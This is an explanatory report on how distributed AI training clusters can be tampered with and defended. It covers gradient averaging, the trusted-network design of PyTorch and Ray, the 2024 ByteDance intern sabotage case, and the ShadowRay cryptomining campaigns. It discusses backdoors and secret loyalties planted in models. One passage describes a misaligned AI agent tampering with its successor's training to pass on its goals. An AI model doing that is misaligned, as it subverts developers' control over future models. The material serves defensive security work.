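# Weak links in distributed training clusters and the integrity of AI models

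## How a large training run works and what it trusts

Distributed training uses many chips at once to build one AI model. The chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), sit in servers connected by a fast network. Each chip does part of the arithmetic, and at every step the chips exchange numbers to arrive at one set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The servers also share storage, which holds saved copies of the model, and scheduling software controls what they run. A fault or deliberate change in any of these parts can alter the weights. Researchers who work on the security of training clusters study how this could happen and how it could be detected.

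A single chip has too little memory to train a large model and would take too long. In *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and that training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the weights themselves. They roughly estimate that a single GPU would need more than three years to train even a model of 1.3 billion weights on a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on 16,000 GPUs, according to Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. PyTorch, a widely used open-source training framework, has a start-up service through which the processes of a job find one another, and its developers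 have benchmarked that service on jobs of up to 98,304 processes.

### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of text, typically one to ten million tokens for a large language model. Each chip runs a share of the batch through the model, which predicts the next token at every position. The chip then computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were, and works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which contains a number for each weight indicating how to change it to reduce the loss.

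Avesani and colleagues work through a small example in which eight GPUs train a model with 128 million weights, about the size of OpenAI's early GPT-2. The batch holds 524,288 tokens, so each GPU processes 65,536. It does this in two portions to fit its memory, then adds the two gradients together. Each GPU then holds 128 million gradient numbers, which take up 256 megabytes and differ between GPUs because each processed different text. For a model with 405 billion weights, a full set of gradients would take up 810 gigabytes.

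All-reduce is the operation that combines these sets so that every chip receives the same result. If each of the eight GPUs sent its whole gradient to the other seven, each would send about 1.8 gigabytes. Most systems use a method that sends less data, usually a ring for large messages. The *p* chips form a logical circle, and each splits its gradient into *p* chunks. The chunks travel round the circle, and each chip adds its own numbers to a chunk before passing it on, until every chip holds the finished total for one chunk. Then the totals travel round until every chip has all of them. For a gradient of size *M*, each chip sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*, which is 448 megabytes in the example and never exceeds 2*M* however many chips there are. The number of rounds, 2(*p* − 1), does grow with the number of chips, so a tree-shaped pattern with fewer rounds is often faster for small messages.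 A collective-communication library, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, selects the pattern and carries out the exchange.

Each chip then runs the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into new weights. In the simplest version, the new weight is the old weight minus a small multiple of the gradient. Most optimisers used for language models also keep running averages of past gradients. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, used a common one, AdamW, set so that the first running average keeps nine-tenths of its old value at every step and adds one-tenth of the new gradient. A wrong gradient therefore keeps affecting the weights after the step in which it arrived. Ten steps later, about 35 per cent of its original contribution to that average remains.

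The run periodically saves a checkpoint to shared storage. This file, which can be in one of several formats, holds a copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages so that training can resume from it. Something is always breaking in a cluster of thousands of machines, and the orchestration layer, the software that starts, places, monitors and restarts jobs, handles these failures. When a fault corrupts the calculation, the typical response, according to Altenbernd and colleagues, is to pause the run, find the source and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continues from whatever that checkpoint contains.

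In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and reads different text. Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers combine data parallelism with two other arrangements. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a consecutive group of the model's layers, and the chips pass intermediate results forward and gradients back. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across chips, which combine their partial results by all-reduce, typically four times per layer over one forward and backward pass. All-reduce therefore carries the model's intermediate results as well as its gradients. Tensor parallelism creates so much traffic that developers usually keep each tensor-parallel group within one server.

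### A wrong number in the average

Four chips in a data-parallel run have each computed a gradient for the same weight. The table shows the step first with the correct values, then with the fourth value altered before it is added to the sum.

| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 | Average that all four receive | After clipping at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
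| One value altered | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

The average is five times too large, and all four chips receive it. They make the same wrong update and finish the step with identical weights, so comparing their copies does not reveal the error. In a ring, the chips pass along a running total, so the others never receive the 4.3 itself. The total goes 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and then 5.0 where it should reach 1.0, and the chip that receives the 5.0 cannot work out what each of the others contributed.

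Comparing copies is still worth doing because it can catch a mistake that a chip makes after the exchange, while updating its own weights. Such a mistake makes the chip's copy differ from the rest, and a checksum (a short number computed from the data) reveals the difference. An earlier proposal recommended comparing checksums across copies. Altenbernd and colleagues object that this misses errors from the forward or backward pass, which spread to every copy when the chips combine their gradients.

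Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard against unstable training, reduces this error slightly. The software computes the norm of the averaged gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a limit, often 1.0, the software multiplies every entry by the limit divided by the norm. With only one weight, the norm is the absolute value of the gradient, so a limit of 1.0 reduces 1.25 to 1.0 and leaves the correct 0.25 unchanged. The update is then four times the correct size instead of five.

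In a real model, clipping uses a single norm for billions of weights, so an error in one weight's gradient can shrink the gradients of all the others. Suppose the other weights' gradients have a combined norm of 0.9. With the correct value of 0.25 for the remaining weight, the total norm is about 0.93 and clipping does nothing. If that value is altered to 1.25, the total is about 1.54, so the software multiplies every gradient by 0.65 to bring the norm down to 1. The altered gradient becomes 0.81, still more than three times its correct value, while every other gradient falls to 65 per cent of its correct value. Clipping limits the length of the step but doesn't correct its direction. All the chips apply the same scaling, so their copies of the model still match.

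The norm before clipping is more informative. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the matrix multiplications of a 60-million-weight model on a single GPU. In most runs the norm peaked at about 2, but some faults in the backward pass drove it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and a few drove it to infinity. A developer who records the norm at every step would catch errors of that size. But these faults were bit flips whose values no one chose. A deliberate change could be small, so an ordinary-looking norm is weaker evidence against tampering than against broken hardware.

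### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means keeping secrets from people who should not have them, which for an AI company mostly means preventing theft of the weights. Availability means keeping systems running. Integrity, in the case of AI, means that nobody has altered a model, its training data or its infrastructure secretly or without authorisation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, argue that integrity has had the least attention. Outages cost companies money at once, so companies have a financial incentive to maintain availability, and the RAND Corporation has published a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent framework for preventing tampering.

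Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by its purpose. Model sabotage makes a model less capable or wastes its training, while model subversion makes it behave in ways that serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present, which makes it harder to find. For example, a coding model might write insecure code only when it meets a certain phrase. Banerjee and Aarne treat secret loyalties as the most extreme form, where a model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations without needing a trigger.

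Sabotage seems easier to catch because a weaker model scores worse on tests, but Banerjee, in a shorter essay on the same subject, notes that some damage may show in real use and not on benchmarks. Even a visible drop may be hard to trace to its cause. His historical examples come from weapons programmes. The CIA's Operation Merlin passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran, and Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. He suspects that the most successful operations never become public, so a short list of known cases is poor evidence that such sabotage is rare.

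The cluster's share of this danger is open to dispute. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for both kinds of attack. They give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they think such changes are easy to notice, but they do worry that an attacker could swap the legitimate weights for a poisoned set trained elsewhere. They call attacks that slow development through bugs in the training infrastructure "quite plausible" but exclude them from their study.

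The defence against a swap is well understood. A developer can compute a hash of the finished weights, a fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and later compare it with the hash of the model in use. This comparison does not work during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step. A developer could instead record the weights, gradients, random seeds and data used at each step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a serious obstacle. They see more promise in runs that auditors can repeat exactly, and say the methods still need research.

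### Who might tamper

Banerjee and Aarne regard states as the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled teams and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws. Their main deterrent is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if caught.

Insiders already have access that outside attackers must first gain. They may act out of grievance or ideology, or because a foreign intelligence service recruited them, so an insider threat can also be a state threat. Training engineers have direct access to the data, code and weights. Executives have less technical access but can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

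A misaligned AI agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, is a newer kind of insider. AI companies already use models to write code and intend to automate more of their research. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a misaligned model would have many chances to tamper with its successor's training, for instance to pass on its goals. They thought models at the time were probably not capable enough to do this, but expected that to change soon.

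The remaining attackers are outsiders who get in with an employee's stolen password or through a service left open to the internet. Banerjee and Aarne expect little tampering from ordinary criminals, because ransomware and theft pay better. They count terrorist groups as possible attackers but expect them to try crude methods, such as planting bad text where developers will collect it. A criminal who breaks into a cluster for another reason, such as to use its GPUs, may still reach the same machines as someone who wants to tamper with a model.

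### Two questions of trust

A developer may ask whether the cluster did what its engineers told it to do. A customer, a regulator or a foreign government asks whether to believe the developer's account of the run. Evidence that answers the first question may be worthless for the second. The developer owns the machines, the logs and the checkpoints, and can repeat a suspicious step to see whether the result changes. Outsiders see only the records the developer gives them, which it could have edited beforehand. Tampering by executives is the hardest case, since the people who vouch for the model would be the ones who altered it. An honest developer may also give a false account by accident, if it describes the run it planned without knowing that the cluster did something different.

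*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design that gives outsiders evidence of how one kind of privacy-preserving training was carried out. An ordinary GPU does the training, and a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter, recomputes some of the steps. If the two results differ by more than a set tolerance, training stops. At the end, the protected area issues a certificate that all the steps it audited were consistent with the declared procedure. For those steps, an outsider who accepts the certificate has to trust the hardware rather than the developer's word.

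### The trusted-network assumption

Much of the software that runs a training cluster trusts every machine that can reach it. Suppliers are open about this design choice, called the trusted-network assumption. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as of version 2.6, states that the framework's distributed features are for internal communication only. These features have no authorisation checks, send messages unencrypted and "accept connections from anywhere", so anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the person running the job.

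Other suppliers also leave this responsibility to the user. NCCL does not encrypt network traffic by default, and NVIDIA's *Setup* page makes users responsible for providing a secure network. AMD's *Security considerations* for Primus, its own training framework, list no built-in authentication or authorisation and leave protection to the surrounding scheduler, network and storage. Ray, a popular system for running jobs across many machines, is meant to run in "a safe network environment" with trusted code, according to its *Security* page.

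The assumption also affects what counts as a flaw. In 2024 someone reported a vulnerability in RemoteModule, the part of PyTorch that lets one process use a piece of a model on another machine. It is listed in the public register of security flaws as CVE-2024-48063. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the severity as 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker who can reach the service over the network can run code on the machine without an account. The entry covers versions up to 2.4.1 and lists 2.5.0 as fixed. It also notes that several parties dispute the report, saying PyTorch's distributed computing is meant to behave this way.

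The PyTorch developers say they left out authorisation and encryption "for performance reasons", which the timing of a training step makes understandable. In an example of tensor parallelism by Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs must complete an all-reduce of about 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds on the forward pass. The chips cannot continue until it finishes, so any delay for a security check adds directly to training time.

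Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured how much full protection slows training. They studied GPUs in a mode that encrypts every message leaving a chip and attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Much of the slowdown comes from the ring. Every chip has to decrypt and check each chunk, add its own numbers, and encrypt the result again, and the number of hand-overs grows with the number of chips. Training software also sends gradients in many small messages while the backward pass is still running, which normally saves time but here multiplies the security work. When the researchers bundled the gradients into fewer, larger messages, GPT-2-XL still ran 3.03 times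 slower than without protection.

These figures are for a strict setting in which even the cables between GPUs inside one server are untrusted. A developer who trusts the inside of each server has fewer messages to protect. Suppliers have begun to offer partial protection. NVIDIA now documents an optional encrypted mode for NCCL, but it covers only ordinary network connections. It doesn't cover the fast links between GPUs or RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor. Ray has offered access tokens since version 2.52.0, but a cluster that uses them still needs a closed network.

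A closed network gives little protection against someone who already works inside it. Ray can run several jobs on one cluster, but it is not designed to isolate them from one another and has no access controls for the developers who share it. Its documentation advises anyone who needs that isolation to run separate clusters.

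## The ByteDance intern who disrupted model training in 2024

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. The intern, Tian Keyu, has since admitted stopping another intern's training jobs but disputes most of the other accusations. As of December 2026, no other developer appears to have publicly confirmed that someone deliberately tampered with one of its training runs.

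### From the dismissal to the court ruling

Tian had been an intern at ByteDance since 2021 and worked in its commercial technology team, where his research included image generation. In an internal notice of 5 November 2024, the company told staff that he had written and altered code in June and July to attack the training jobs of a research project. It said he did this because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance ended his internship in August and left further discipline to his university. It also reported him to two industry alliances against corporate fraud, according to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*.

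The case became widely known only in October, when posts about it spread on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, describes posts claiming that a trainee had in effect planted a virus in the company's training system and caused up to $10 million in damage. Other posts said he attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". In a public statement on 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project and that it had dismissed him. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

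ByteDance said the rumours "seriously exaggerated" both the number of GPUs involved, put at more than 8,000, and the financial loss. English-language reports give the rumoured loss as either millions or tens of millions of dollars, while the Chinese phrase means roughly ten million dollars or more. The company did not publish its own figures, so its statement does not establish the actual scale.

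The closest thing to an official estimate of the damage is ByteDance's civil claim for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), which the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted on 25 November. ByteDance also sought 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the damages claim was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. It is about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million, and ByteDance had no reason to set it low.

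People inside ByteDance said the company also sued because Tian had repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and told the police that people were spreading lies about him, according to *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技. Tian denies blaming anyone else. He says he went to the police, after checking with ByteDance, to find out who had written the online posts, because the company had asked him.

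The court later ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. No settlement has been reported.

The judgment is unpublished, and accounts differ on whether the 500,000 yuan includes Tian's forfeited wages. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy and wrote that the court ordered Tian to pay the 500,000 yuan and also to forfeit all his wages. Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as the sum of his three years' wages and some of the company's legal costs. More importantly, outsiders cannot see what the court found about the tampering's method, duration or effects.

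### Three accounts of the tampering

Tian gave his fullest account in a podcast released on 12 October 2026, shortly after news that his new AI company had raised nearly $30 million. Former colleagues then circulated a long written reply, based on their recollections, internal records and excerpts of code, and urged investors to check his story. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), by the outlet 字母榜, compares both accounts with ByteDance's notices. The three accounts agree on almost nothing except that Tian interfered with other people's training jobs.

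| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About five occasions in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Target | A research project in the commercial technology team | The jobs of one fellow intern | Two research projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Method, in general terms | Writing and altering code | Running a program that stopped or froze jobs | Altering shared training software and a model file, and stopping parts of jobs |
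| Motive | Dissatisfaction with the sharing of resources | Anger at an intern who stopped other people's jobs | Competition for GPUs with his own project |

In Tian's version, a new intern had been taking over colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs. Members of the group complained to their leader, who did not solve the problem. Tian then had a GPT model write a program that would stop or freeze the new intern's jobs, and he ran it by hand. He says he never lacked GPUs and never touched anyone else's experiments. He says what he did was wrong and that he apologised at a large internal meeting in late July 2024, and he accepts the damages. He rejects the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press has used for the case from the start.

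The colleagues describe a much longer campaign. They say it began in March with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that interns ran on no more than 100 GPUs. In April ByteDance started Goku, a video-generation project, which at first received about as many GPUs as Tian's own image project but began to receive more in June. The colleagues say Goku became the main target between May and July, and they link this to competition for chips.

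The colleagues say that Goku's training first broke down every day or two, and later could barely run for two or three hours at a time. Then the loss began to jump so often that experiments became meaningless. For the worst month or two, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock and held handover meetings every morning and evening. The colleagues say the faults looked like random software errors, numerical trouble or failing infrastructure. Because many GPUs were working at once and only a few machines were showing faults, the team could not easily tell whether the cause lay in the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. When a run recovered after a change, they could not be sure that the change had fixed anything.

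None of the three parties is neutral. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public and to stress it in court. Tian has a company to promote, and the colleagues say he wrecked months of their work. 凤凰网科技 looked up three people who had signed the reply and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project, so the reply seems to come from people who were there. 字母榜 counted five names but noted that none of them had yet commented publicly. No court is known to have accepted the colleagues' allegations, and outsiders cannot authenticate the code and records.

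ByteDance said in its notice that Tian altered code over about two months. This supports the colleagues' account on an important point, because it is hard to reconcile with five manual interventions in ten days, but it does not support their starting date of March. The claim that he sat in on the search for the cause began as an anonymous rumour, but named people now support it.

### Why this was sabotage

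All three accounts describe model sabotage. The harm was failed runs, lost computing time and months of work by engineers. Nobody alleges subversion, which would mean that Tian tried to make a model serve his own ends. Anything he gained came from stopping other people's training jobs, not from what a finished model would do. "Poisoning" is a misleading name for the case because in AI research it usually means planting bad training data to change what a model learns.

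Goku's engineers knew for months that something was wrong because their runs kept crashing, but even with engineers on watch day and night, the search took until the end of July. Someone who wanted to subvert a model would want the training to succeed, and so would give colleagues no such reason to look. The case is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a team would notice subversion.

Tian had a company account, could log in to machines that ran other people's work, and by his own description had been in the group longer than any other intern. The closed network that suppliers recommend would have made no difference, because he already worked inside it.

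The intern's colleagues say he belonged to the chat group where they discussed the faults and attended meetings about them, so he knew which explanations they were considering. They allege that he changed his code in response. They had opened the discussion to everyone involved because they had not considered that a participant might be causing the faults.

### How the team found the altered code

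According to the colleagues, on 30 July 2024 a team member investigating a fault noticed strange changes to the part of PyTorch that loads training data on one machine. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. When the team leader asked about this, Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence and set the matter aside for the day.

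On 31 July another member found suspicious programs in Tian's personal directory. The engineers stopped their other work and compared the programs with the faults of the previous months. ByteDance's security team then questioned Tian. He has not given a detailed account of the discovery, but he says the company quickly removed his access, including to its internal messaging system.

In this account, the discovery depended partly on luck, because someone happened to read the right file on the right machine. The login records then narrowed the suspects to two. The records listed who had been on the machine but not what each person had done there, so Tian's explanation held for a day.

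### Controls against an insider

RAND's framework for preventing the theft of model weights also includes measures against insiders. It recommends keeping copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and running a programme to detect insider threats. Restricting access reduces the number of possible saboteurs as well as thieves. Other measures against theft work poorly against sabotage. Monitoring for large files leaving the company would have found nothing at ByteDance, where the alleged damage took place entirely inside the cluster.

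Code review, the most familiar control on code, requires a colleague to approve each change before it enters the shared version. The former colleagues published what they say is a record of a change Tian made in ByteDance's code repository in March 2024, and a reviewer might have questioned such a change. But they also allege that he altered the copy of PyTorch installed on the machines, which a review of the repository would not cover. For review to protect a training run, the cluster has to build its software from the approved code and check, before a job starts, that the installed files still match it. A hash of each file is enough for this check, provided that the person under suspicion cannot change the list of correct hashes.

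Separating permissions would prevent some of the tampering. An ordinary researcher could stop or modify only their own jobs, and a different group would control the shared software. Even in Tian's mild version of events, at least two interns could interrupt jobs that were not theirs. He says he could enter another intern's program and stop it, and that this intern had administrator rights and used them to shut down other people's work. Strict separation would make it harder for researchers to debug one another's runs, because they need access to one another's machines to do so. A team can reduce this difficulty by granting access for a limited time and recording its use.

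The login records were useful at ByteDance because they were still accurate when the team consulted them. Someone with wide access to a machine may be able to edit its records, but a tamper-evident log makes such edits visible. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain of hashes after it. The system also sends copies to a separate machine that cluster users cannot alter. The log should record file changes and commands as well as logins. With that detail, the team could have checked Tian's explanation on the day he gave it.

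ByteDance's engineers spent months testing technical explanations before anyone checked who had logged in to an affected machine. That order was reasonable, because hardware and software faults are far more common than sabotage. But a team can decide in advance to check access records when a fault has gone unexplained for, say, two weeks. Giving that check to a few people outside the project would keep a possible culprit from following the investigation.

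Comparison with known-good runs addresses the engineers' main difficulty, telling tampering apart from ordinary faults. A team keeps a short reference job with fixed data and settings and records the loss at every step. When a real run misbehaves, the team runs the reference job on the suspect machines. A result far from the recorded one suggests a problem with the machines or their installed software, while a matching result points to the new model's code and data. The reference copy must come from somewhere the insider could not reach.

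The colleagues say that Tian had altered the LlamaGen project's copy of a published language model, which LlamaGen used to interpret written prompts. The project's developers eventually downloaded the model again from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and the problem disappeared, but they did not find out at the time why the old copy had failed. Comparing the two copies' hashes would have shown that the file had changed, which could have prompted a search for the person or fault responsible four months before the discovery in July.

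A reference job can miss faults that come and go. The Goku team reran jobs on different machines, but the faults did not reliably reappear, so a clean result proved little. Even runs that nobody has tampered with can differ slightly, so a team needs to know how large those differences normally are before it treats one as suspicious.

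## Attacks on Ray and the software that schedules training jobs

Tian could interfere with other people's jobs because he could log in to their machines. Ray, an open-source system for running jobs across many machines, for years had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach it over the network could submit jobs to it. Criminals have exploited this since at least September 2023, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. The investigators who uncovered the two known campaigns did not report any altered models, although the attackers' access would often have let them alter one.

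### What a submitted job can do

Ray lets a developer write a program on a laptop and run it on anything from one machine to thousands. It includes tools for preparing data, training models and serving finished models to users. The company Anyscale develops it, and the PyTorch Foundation took over as the project's host in October 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025).

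To use a cluster, a developer sends a job to a service on the head node, the machine that coordinates the others. Ray finds machines with free processors and starts the job there. The job can be any Python program or operating system command. Ray does not restrict what the job does, because people use Ray for many kinds of work. Anyone permitted to submit a job can therefore run code of their choice on the cluster. Anyscale acknowledged this in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), where it described Ray's core purpose as providing "arbitrary remote code execution", a phrase security researchers normally use for the worst kind of flaw.

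A job normally has the same rights as the account that runs Ray. Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, examined exposed clusters in early 2024 and found that many ran as root, the account with full control of a machine. A job with root rights can read and change every file on the machine, and usually anything on shared storage that the machine can write to. In a training cluster, that may include the training data, code and checkpoints.

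### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale had fixed four of them by version 2.8.1. It did not fix the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which is that Ray does not check who submits a job. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* rates its severity 9.8 out of 10, because an attacker needs only network access to run code, but marks it as disputed.

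Anyscale's argument assumes that Ray runs on a trusted network, with the security boundary outside the cluster. Another of the reported flaws let a person run code by sending a malformed request to the dashboard, Ray's web page for managing a cluster. Anyscale fixed it but pointed out that the same person could have run the same code through an ordinary request, and so gained nothing from the flaw. By this reasoning, Anyscale said in its update, the missing login is not a vulnerability or even a bug. The company also feared that users would rely too heavily on a login and neglect to isolate their clusters, but it promised to add one in a later release as an extra layer of defence.

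The argument is consistent, and the researchers who found the problem gave similar advice. Bishop Fox (2023) recommended running Ray on an isolated network and controlling access by other means. The argument's weakness is how users ran Ray in practice. Oligo found popular installation templates that made the dashboard reachable on every network the machine was connected to, which can include the internet if no firewall blocks it. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster, encouraged the same setting. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard accepted jobs.

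The dispute made exposed clusters harder to find. Many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, and OSV's database did not contain this one when Oligo looked in 2024. A company could scan its software, receive no warning and still have an open cluster. There was also no corrected version to install, so the owner had to change how the cluster was connected.

### The first campaign

Oligo published its findings in March 2024 and named the vulnerability ShadowRay. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. The earliest evidence is from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the vulnerability became public, so someone had evidently found the open service without relying on the CVE.

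Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them already running cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells. A reverse shell is a remote command line that a compromised machine opens to an attacker. The attackers had also copied files of hashed passwords. Oligo found that they could reach database passwords and login tokens for OpenAI, Slack, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe.

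Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. This is not an estimate of losses. It is based partly on cloud rental prices, which at the time reached $858,480 a year for one machine. At that price, about 1,200 machines would account for the whole sum. Oligo also has a commercial interest in showing such attacks are serious. Its evidence that the attacks happened is more persuasive than its dollar estimate, because the clusters' job histories listed the commands that attackers had submitted.

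### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025 Oligo's researchers reported a second campaign by different attackers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) suggests that it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers kept their malicious programs on GitLab, a site where developers share code, and compromised machines checked there for new versions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers were using GitHub, a similar site, and when GitHub blocked them a week later they opened a new account within two hours.

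Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in it, without having to break into each one separately. A scheduler that can start a legitimate training job on thousands of machines can also distribute an attacker's job to them. The attackers then used compromised clusters to look for other exposed ones, so the campaign spread with little human effort. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the attackers wrote some of the code with a language model, judging by its structure and unusually thorough comments.

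The attackers tried to hide their mining programs. Some of the programs used only about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors and had names that looked like those of ordinary system programs. On one cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. That figure includes honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers, and an exposed server has not necessarily been compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz also describe the growth as tenfold, but an increase from a few thousand to 230,000 is much larger than that. The total is best read as a rough sign that exposure had become much more common.

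### Theft, mining and the missing evidence on models

Reports of the campaigns mix what the attackers did with what they could have done. The table separates the two.

| Part of the cluster | What investigators observed | What the same access could have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and GPUs | Mining, and denial-of-service attacks on other servers | Starving a training job of computing power |
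| Running programs | Attackers stopped programs that competed with their miners | Changing the code of a training job |
| Passwords and tokens | Theft of password hashes and database logins | Entering other company systems, or replacing models on Hugging Face |
| Data and model files | Files within the attackers' reach | Copying or changing data, weights and checkpoints |

Oligo warned in 2024 that attackers could affect a model's accuracy or "infect models during the training phase", but it did not describe a case of either. Lumelsky and Elbaz found model weights on some compromised machines in 2025 and wrote that attackers could steal them. On another server they found a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They did not report that anyone had changed a model either.

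The absence of such a report is weak evidence that no model was altered. The investigators studied job histories, running programs and stolen credentials, but they do not mention comparing any model's weights with a clean copy. Commands typed into a reverse shell may not appear in Ray's job history. But these attackers had little reason to alter models, because they were making money from mining and a model that suddenly behaved oddly could have exposed them.

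The mining may still have damaged training by accident. In 2025 rival groups competed for the same machines, and their scripts stopped any program other than their own miner that used more than a quarter of a processor's time. Lumelsky and Elbaz say this often ended legitimate work, though they do not say how much of it was training. A team whose training job stopped this way would have seen an unexplained crash, much as the engineers on ByteDance's Goku project did.

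### An optional login and newer flaws

Ray added a login in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, about a week after Oligo published its second report. Every machine and user of the cluster must present a token, which is a secret string, but the login was off by default. On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck registered the lack of a default login as a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, VulnCheck withdrew it on 2 December after the CVE programme ruled that it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. The programme also found that it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, which remains listed as disputed.

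The CVE programme accepted Anyscale's position in one case and left the question unresolved in the other. Neither decision changed the risk to a cluster with an open dashboard. Ray's developers fixed two other, less controversial flaws.

| Vulnerability | Affected part | Access needed | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 | Job submission | Network access to the service | Run any code on the cluster | No patch; isolate the cluster and turn on tokens |
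| CVE-2025-62593 | Dashboard and job submission before 2.52.0 | A developer running Ray visits a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari | Run any code on the developer's machine | Version 2.52.0 |
| CVE-2026-27482 | Dashboard before 2.54.0 | Access from the same network, or through a user's browser, to a reachable dashboard | Delete jobs or shut down Ray's model-serving software | Version 2.54.0 |

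CVE-2025-62593 allowed an outsider to reach Ray on a closed network through the browser of a developer running it. Ray's developers had added a check to stop web pages from sending commands to a copy of Ray on the same computer, but a malicious page could evade it. On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it.

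In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a response published by Anyscale, Saglam (2026) accepts that the listing is accurate and stresses that the fix had been available for almost nine months. A token would also have blocked this attack, since a malicious page could neither read nor guess it. CISA's listing shows that someone was exploiting the flaw, but not that the victims were training large models. Compromising a developer's laptop does not by itself give an attacker access to a training cluster, unless the laptop also holds the keys to one.

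CVE-2026-27482 is closer to what Tian admitted doing, because it lets an attacker stop someone else's work. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) rates its effect on availability as high, on integrity as low and on confidentiality as none. The flaw arose because the dashboard blocked web pages from submitting or changing jobs but not from deleting them. A team that saves checkpoints could restart a deleted training job and lose only the work since the last save, but repeated deletions would cause greater losses.

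### Whether Ray now requires a login by default

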